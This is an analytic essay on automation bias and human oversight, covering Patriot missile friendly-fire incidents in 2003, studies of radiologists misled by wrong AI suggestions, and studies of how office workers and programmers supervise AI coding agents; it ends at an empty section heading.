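### How Patriot chooses a target

Patriot entered service in 1984 and defends against aircraft and missiles. Each unit, called a battery, has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

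When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and classifies it by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft's IFF equipment should reply automatically with the right code. MIT Technology Review explains that the crew sees the computer's classification as an icon on a screen. The crew is supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as which friendly aircraft are due back.

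In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. If the crew is too slow or confused to act, Patriot lets the target go in semi-automatic mode but fires at it in automatic mode.

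One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much busier airspace, where an object is more likely to be friendly or hard to identify. Early studies suggested that the software handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

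That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

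### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

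The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry. Patriot's software criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

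The inquiry also criticized the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

The inquiry called the crew "fully trained", while FlightGlobal (2004) described them as newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks. Both can be true, because a crew can meet the Army's standard without much experience. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. If so, a crew could follow the rules and still shoot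 down a friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any missile launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a track classified as a ballistic missile appeared over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying a launcher was enough to fire it. Hawley says the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

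Central Command's summary gave a different account of the track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The Post wrote that the centre then ordered the launch. However, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News report, quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version, in which nobody meant to give an order to fire.

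The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said that no discipline was warranted, while Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. Perhaps the board recommended a reprimand and its superiors disagreed.

Whichever account of the track is right, the second battery's matching report was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 tracks, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track once in a million. If the same interference or software flaw causes both errors, the figure stays close to one in 1,000.

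### What the official findings explain

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas; eight engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success. The board also found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. Largely automatic operation and training crews to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in this war.

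That ratio affects how far crews can trust a warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would report about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. In a war with the same number of sorties but 900 real missiles, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be wrong. Trusting the software would be sensible in that war but dangerous in the first, even though crews would see the same icons in both.

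The IFF failure largely explains the Tornado shootdown. The RAF inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 shootdown began with a false track, the IFF failure explains much less of it, because there would have been no aircraft at that track to reply. Faulty classification explains why the wrong icon appeared in both cases, but not why people accepted it.

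Poor communications help explain the shooting down of the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that fired on it had little contact with other units. In the F/A-18 case, communications worked well enough to spread the mistake between units. Better communications are still worth having, but they can correct an error only if another unit has better information.

### Why supervising can be harder than operating

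Hawley mainly wanted to know why trained people accepted a wrong classification. In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory spent the summer and autumn reviewing documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) blamed designers who had automated every function they could and left the crew to monitor the result. It also blamed automation bias among the crews, but traced that bias to what the Army had taught them.

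His argument that automation requires more expertise starts with what an operator knows when making a decision. Someone who controls each engagement builds up a picture of the airspace while working, but a supervisor is less involved and may have to rebuild that picture in seconds. The supervisor also needs to understand how the software classifies tracks and when it is likely to be wrong. The cases that require intervention are unusual, so routine practice is poor preparation for them.

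After 1991, the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training, which concentrated on rote drills that qualified soldiers for duty. Hawley argues that such crews become brittle in the same way as the software, because both fail in unfamiliar situations. This seriously weakens human oversight, since a person who makes mistakes on the same cases as the machine adds little protection, even if they handle the easy cases well.

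Hawley had predicted this trouble and later spent five years working on remedies, so he has a stake in the diagnosis. But others reached similar conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the drills and a "blind faith in technology". Several years later the Pentagon's director of testing, J. Michael Gilmore, said an upgraded Patriot needed operators with more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

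It is less clear how much expertise would have helped. Hawley reports no trial in which veteran and junior crews faced the same false track, and even a veteran with a minute to decide might have fired on the Tornado. By 2017 he had become more doubtful himself, calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, better training would reduce mistakes, but the design would still have to allow for many of them.

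### Training, selection or redesign

Hawley cites research suggesting that operators of systems like Patriot need several years of full-time work to become competent, and says the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep them in one position that long. Suppose soldiers arrive at a steady rate, stay for three years and need two years to become competent. At any time, only a third of them are competent, and a crew of three chosen at random has a 30% chance of having no competent member.

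If better training cut the learning time to one year, two thirds of the operators would be competent. If the Army kept the old training but extended postings to four years, half would be. Without either change, a third would be competent, just enough to put one in every crew of three. Deliberately assigning them this way would take little effort, although one competent operator can't watch every screen.

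The main remedies differ in what they cost and in what remains after the current crews leave.

| Remedy | Main cost | After the current crews leave |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more demanding training | Instructors, equipment and time for every new operator | The skill leaves with them, and the Army pays again |
| More selective staffing and longer postings | Fewer eligible soldiers and less freedom to move them | The benefit lasts if the personnel system keeps to the rules |
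| A default that requires consent to fire | A redesign, some retraining and slower responses to real missiles | The default stays in the equipment |
| Simpler decisions, through better classification and IFF warnings | Engineering, and updates for each new threat | The benefit lasts if someone keeps the software current |

The Army changed the default by replacing the practice of leaving launchers on standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. This is probably the most worthwhile of the four for targets that might be friendly aircraft, because it still works when the crew is new. But according to the RAF, the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, so requiring consent might not have stopped them. Narrower classification criteria could have kept the wrong icon off their screen.

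Requiring consent also takes time, and Hawley accepts that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. The right default therefore depends on the threat. An army could require consent before firing at anything that might be an aircraft and allow automatic fire during a mass missile attack, as long as the crew always knows which rule is in force. The soldiers who fired on the F/A-18 apparently lost track of which rule applied.

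Each design change altered the crews' procedures and so required more training, which mildly surprised Hawley's team. The team also ran a demonstration course in which expert soldiers coached crew members through deliberate practice. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

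### Changes since 2003

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. Requiring permission to fire protects friendly aircraft even when crews are inexperienced, but a ballistic missile may arrive before the crew gets permission.

Other changes involved equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links for battalions and software that was better at identifying aircraft and missiles. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

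By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and was teaching operators to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought this was an important change, but he wrote that courses were not substantially longer, soldiers still moved on too soon, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

The problem also occurs outside Patriot. Being able to stop an engagement is of little use if nobody recognizes in time that they should, as happened on the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* in December 2024. The ship shot down an American F/A-18 after its crew mistook the jet for a missile. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report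 of the engagement.

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets US policy on such weapons. The version current at the start of 2026, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

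These requirements are sensible, but "appropriate" and "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways. Air defence units had already worked for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, that requirement had little effect, and officials could treat it as met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A stricter rule could name the operators in the target audience description, require testers to recruit people like them, and set a maximum rate of wrongful engagements when the software is mistaken.

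On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. The directive would then also apply to staff who supervise targeting software from a headquarters. Their tasks and training may be quite different from a Patriot crew's, so they would need their own target audience description.

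## Radiologists reading scans with AI

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. A hospital that buys AI for them could easily describe its target audience by job title and years of experience, because it already has that information. The description would be useful only if title and experience predict how a radiologist will do with AI, that is, how much the AI improves their readings overall and how often it misleads them when it is wrong.

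### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

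The table shows how often each group chose the right category. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates the score over all 40 mammograms.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Most (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups of radiologists scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still misread most of the scans where the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), scored only slightly above 70%.

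The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every reader saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how they would have done without one. If the least experienced readers would have scored 60% unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the fall came from the help that right suggestions gave.

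*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists using a commercial product that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained a false alarm that the software had actually produced. When the radiologists had the software, they looked at its marks before the original images.

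Without the software, the least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14 in the middle group, which could easily be chance, and stayed at 19 in the most experienced group.

The least experienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups already found about 95% and had little room to improve. Relying on the software helped these three trainees find aneurysms but also led them to order unnecessary scans. The researchers chose scans on which the software had either correctly found an aneurysm or raised a false alarm, so the study provides little evidence of how readers respond when it misses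 one, which is the more dangerous mistake.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 doctors training as radiologists. The doctors read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each doctor saw sensible estimates for some cases and misleading ones for the others. The misleading estimates typically differed from the sensible ones by about 41 percentage points.

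Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was misleading. In the cancer cases, their score fell from 92% to 48%. The score of residents in their fourth and fifth years hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The exercises were in text, so they tested judgment rather than the ability to see a tumour. About half the estimates were misleading, and a real product with that rate would probably be withdrawn.

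In all three experiments, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead, but the results were much less consistent on how much experience is enough to prevent this. Fourth-year residents resisted being misled in one experiment, while radiologists with over 15 years' experience got more than half of the misleading cases wrong in another. The fourth-year residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Recent practice at the task may matter more than total years of experience, although that experiment can't separate the two.

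### Who gains on average

Most of the advice radiologists get from a good AI system is right, so a hospital also needs to know the system's overall effect. A 2024 analysis by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays, such as finding a rib fracture. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes without. The researchers defined error as the difference between a radiologist's estimate and the average estimate of five chest specialists. If a radiologist said 70% and the specialists averaged 50%, the error was 20 points.

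The AI's effect varied from person to person. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, when unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. "Some are helped while others are hurt by it," Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, said in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*

The researchers used three facts about each radiologist to try to predict who would benefit from AI: whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialized in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None predicted the benefit reliably. When the researchers combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, while the rest improved by 0.09. Unaided skill was not a reliable predictor either, so the weakest radiologists did not consistently gain the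 most.

This went against the common belief that less experienced readers generally gain the most from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, still reports that pattern, and it may well hold for fractures, where the comparison often includes emergency doctors and other non-specialists. Outside fractures, the evidence is thin. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found that many studies had only one reader in an experience group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), which pooled studies of lung nodules, found that the studies defined "junior" inconsistently and that only one study reported results for senior readers.

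In some studies, the least experienced radiologists did not gain the most from AI. In a 2025 study of six radiologists, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction*, the senior ones gained more than the junior ones. In Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents reading mammograms by 4.7 percentage points, of senior residents by 8.7 and of consultants by 2.0, according to *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025). A hospital there that gave its most junior staff priority would have missed the largest gain in sensitivity.

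### How luck can make weak readers seem to gain most

A radiologist's score on a short test depends on skill and luck. The lowest scorers have usually had some bad luck, and on the next test their luck will be ordinary on average, so they will tend to improve even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose four radiologists each get 80% of cases right in the long run. They read 20 cases alone, then another 20 with an AI that has no effect.

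| Radiologist | Score alone | Expected score with the useless AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

A's apparent gain and D's apparent loss would disappear if researchers ranked the readers on one set of unaided cases and measured their gains against a different set. Without AI, both would average about 80% on the second set. Anyone who took the original figures at face value would give the AI to A and keep it away from D.

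The 2024 team used this method, which they call split sampling. When they instead measured unaided error and benefit from AI on the same cases, each extra point of error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. With separate cases, they could not distinguish the relationship from zero.

Radiologists differ in skill, so only part of the apparent gain is an illusion. Suppose their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 80%. On a 20-case test, luck adds a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points. Skill then accounts for 25 / (25 + 80), or 24%, of the variance in scores, and someone who scores 10 points below average will typically appear to gain 7.6 points from a useless AI. With 200 cases, the false gain for the same shortfall is 2.4 points. Small studies that report big benefits for weak readers deserve some suspicion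 unless they used separate sets of cases to identify those readers and to measure their gains.

The latest analysis, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), partly supports the old belief that less skilled radiologists gain more from AI. Martin used all 227 radiologists from the wider experiment that supplied the 2024 data, and measured each one's skill on cases other than the one being analyzed. Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more.

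The calibration result weakened when Martin measured calibration in other ways, and neither link was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. It is still plausible that calibration helps, because using advice well requires knowing when your own judgment is likely to be wrong. Weaker readers probably gain slightly more, but 0.7 points is only seven extra correct findings in a thousand, which is too few to justify choosing who gets AI on that basis.

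### Why the studies seem to disagree

The small experiments mostly measured how people respond to wrong advice, while the 2024 analysis measured the net effect of all the advice they received, and the two measures can give quite different results for the same people. Novices can gain more than experts from one product and lose more from another, depending on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, a novice gains 15 percentage points in accuracy when the AI is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, while an expert gains 4 and loses 10. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the novice gains 9.5 points on average and the expert 2.6. If it is wrong in three cases in ten, as in the mammogram experiment, the novice loses 1.5 points and the expert 0.2.

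Bad advice also made the radiologists in the 2024 analysis less accurate, but they seldom received it. In about 176,000 assessments, the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the 371 assessments where the estimate was more than 80 points off, their error rose by nearly 17 points.

Planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than real ones. Software often makes mistakes on confusing scans, which the radiologist may find confusing too, whereas a researcher can plant a mistake on a clear scan. Radiologists might therefore catch more mistakes in an experiment than they would at work.

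The way the AI gives its advice may also matter, as a probability may be easier to resist than a ready-made category. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment behind the 2024 data, showed radiologists a list of probabilities after they had studied 50 examples of the AI's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports the reverse of automation bias. The radiologists moved towards the AI's view, but not far enough. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, even though these came from the same X-ray. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

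Sample size also explains some of the disagreement. The drops among the least experienced readers in the mammogram and resident experiments were too large to attribute to chance. Finer comparisons are less reliable when a group has three or five members, because one unusual person can shift the average a lot.

The studies also covered different career stages. The least experienced readers in the aneurysm study had spent a year or less in the specialty, whereas the 2024 analysis compared working professionals who had more than six years of experience with those who had less. People probably learn a lot about when to doubt a suggestion in their first few years, and much less between their seventh and twelfth.

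*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system's use of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, and its results fit this explanation. When the software flagged a clot, the most experienced quarter of radiologists agreed 80.6% of the time. Agreement in the other quarters ranged up to 87.2%, with no clear trend by experience. Individual radiologists differed far more, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all. The comparison included only radiologists who sign the final report, not trainees. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a radiologist who accepts every flag may be right to do so.

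Listing "trainee" in a target audience description is therefore useful to a designer, at least as a warning about wrong suggestions, but "twelve years' experience" adds very little.

### A screening programme that improved

A health service can get better results from AI without knowing which of its radiologists will benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas.

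In the trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group, which works out to roughly 82 cases with AI and 93 without.

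The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The result was compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its aim, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening work also fell by 44%, and notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

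This is much stronger evidence than any of the reader experiments, because it comes from real patients and a complete programme. But the researchers randomized women, not radiologists, so the main results cannot show which readers improved. The programme's sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could happen even if eight in ten readers gained 10 points and the other two lost 6.5. The results also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the AI's help during reading. Perhaps most readers were no better with AI than without it, and the programme improved because the sorting made better use of their time.

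### Testing each reader

Since titles predict so little, the 2024 team suggested measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. The hospital study supports this, because large differences between radiologists remained after five years of use. It also shows that counting how often someone agrees with the AI is not enough. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image. One group did so for 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both agreed with 81% of the AI's flags. The first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second checking it carefully.

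A useful test needs many cases with known answers. If a radiologist with 80% accuracy reads 200 cases alone and 200 others with AI, the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from chance alone, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 2 points.

Planting mistakes among the AI's suggestions is more efficient. If 20 suggestions are wrong, a radiologist who tends to follow half of such mistakes will usually follow between 6 and 14, while one who tends to follow a tenth will rarely follow more than four. A hospital could use this test to find its most easily misled readers in an afternoon, but could not rank the rest.

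It could then retrain those readers or adjust the software for them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a 2026 study of eye screening, suggests pairing a reader who seldom calls an image abnormal with a more sensitive AI setting. The researchers did not test settings tailored to each reader, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

### Reading first, then seeing the suggestion

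Another option is to hide the AI's suggestion until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested it with 94 radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. Each participant judged three examinations before seeing the AI's output. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and not when students looked at abnormal X-rays. Recording an opinion first therefore did not remove the harm from the AI's mistakes, and we can't tell whether it reduced that harm because the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's output first.

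Agarwal and his colleagues also had 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. Their overall finding of no average gain includes these readers. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) also found no improvement when readers saw the AI's suggestion during the reading, and less experienced readers were more inclined to change their ratings.

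Reading a scan before looking at the software's marks also takes longer. Radiologists who looked at the aneurysm software's marks first averaged 136 seconds per scan, compared with 179 without the software. A full unaided reading would probably use up most of that saving.

The AI's suggestion has to stay hidden everywhere, including in the list of waiting scans, until the radiologist has formed an independent first opinion. In the study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the list of waiting mammograms showed which ones the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI software, then switched to another program for the rest.

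Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output is probably still worth the time for trainees. They are the easiest to mislead, they need the practice, and recording their first opinions would give the hospital the unaided scores it needs to test them.

### Dividing the cases

The third option is to stop asking radiologists to weigh the AI's advice on every scan. Agarwal and his colleagues calculated that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, because people combine the AI's view with their own so poorly. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes a 2025 editorial in which Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles, including an arrangement in which AI handles some cases entirely. Agarwal's calculation used experimental readings and the opinions of five specialists, so it does not show what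 would happen to patients.

Giving AI and radiologists separate roles does not guarantee a better result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared AI with a human as the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI, so the second readers were quite willing to overrule it. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised too many false alarms at its chosen setting.

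The Swedish programme was more cautious. It used AI to choose how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but at least one always did. If AI clears scans without a radiologist, the hospital no longer depends on anyone's ability to doubt the AI, but it also loses the person who might have caught a cancer the AI missed. The hospital could ask radiologists to re-read a random sample of cleared scans, but the sample would have to be large. If the AI missed a cancer in one of every 1,000 scans it cleared, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none of the missed cancers.

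## Office workers and programmers using AI assistants and agents

Office workers and programmers have no licence or standard training for supervising AI. Employers often give everyone the same product, so its users include both people who can check its output and people who can't. An AI assistant answers questions and drafts text. An agent also carries out tasks in steps, for example by searching files, writing code and running commands.

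The same person may be an expert at one task and a novice at the next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It counts a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language as a beginner. An accountant who has never used that language but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert. A job title is therefore a poor guide to who can check the agent's work, much as it was for radiologists.

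The users and their tasks also change quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A description of the target audience written in October would have needed revising by April.

### What the user still has to do

When an agent acts for someone, the user states the goal, approves steps along the way and judges the result. Each task needs different knowledge. For example, an accountant who asks an agent to write a bookkeeping script needs to know the bookkeeping rules to state the goal, including the odd cases at the end of the month. To approve a command, they need to know what it does, which files or databases it can reach, and whether it is reversible. To judge the script, they need to know what a wrong answer would look like and how to test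 for one. The accountant could state the goal and judge the result very well, yet not know whether a command is safe.

Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Someone who approves each step is therefore mostly approving choices they did not make. Experts also delegated more at a time, with a typical prompt leading to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice.

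Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that a model judged that the user achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's. People outside software jobs did nearly as well as those in them (26% and 30%), which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to program.

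Some of the gap in these figures may come from how they were measured. A model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and also leaves the evidence that counts as success.

### Understanding the work or finishing it

In a much smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company use the same agent for the same data analysis task. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills.

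The task came from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions noted that the data did not record who had left. Without human guidance, the agent invented a stand-in for leaving from the other information, then predicted the stand-in from that same information. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, then use working hours to predict who will leave. The model would look almost perfectly accurate but provide no evidence about who actually leaves.

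Experts more often explored the data, broke the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted its output. One designer sent only two prompts, first giving the agent the whole brief and then asking whether the result met the requirements. The designer's notebook, a document that combines code with its results, was complete, but the designer scored zero on the researchers' questions about how it worked.

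| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced working code and example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a model with the circular error and missed it | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, while the others completed 76%. The time limit probably exaggerates this trade-off. Real applicants had several days for the exercise, and an expert with a day to spare might both finish the work and understand it, but plenty of office work also has tight deadlines.

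Experts understood more on average, but they were hardly better at catching the circular error. If one more novice had caught it, the two rates would have been equal. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the whole job to three additional agents and ran out of time to review their output.

Asking the agent to check its own work did not help much either. Two novices did so and submitted complete notebooks, but neither noticed the error. In a later exercise without AI, most participants caught mistakes that were plain from the text. None noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation meant when the correlation was practically zero. Catching that mistake required comparing the text with the numbers.

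An employer could not learn how closely people supervise their agents just by asking them. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results, although their work was no better. Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses, which is reasonable because the study covered 20 people from one company.

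### What approvals show about attention

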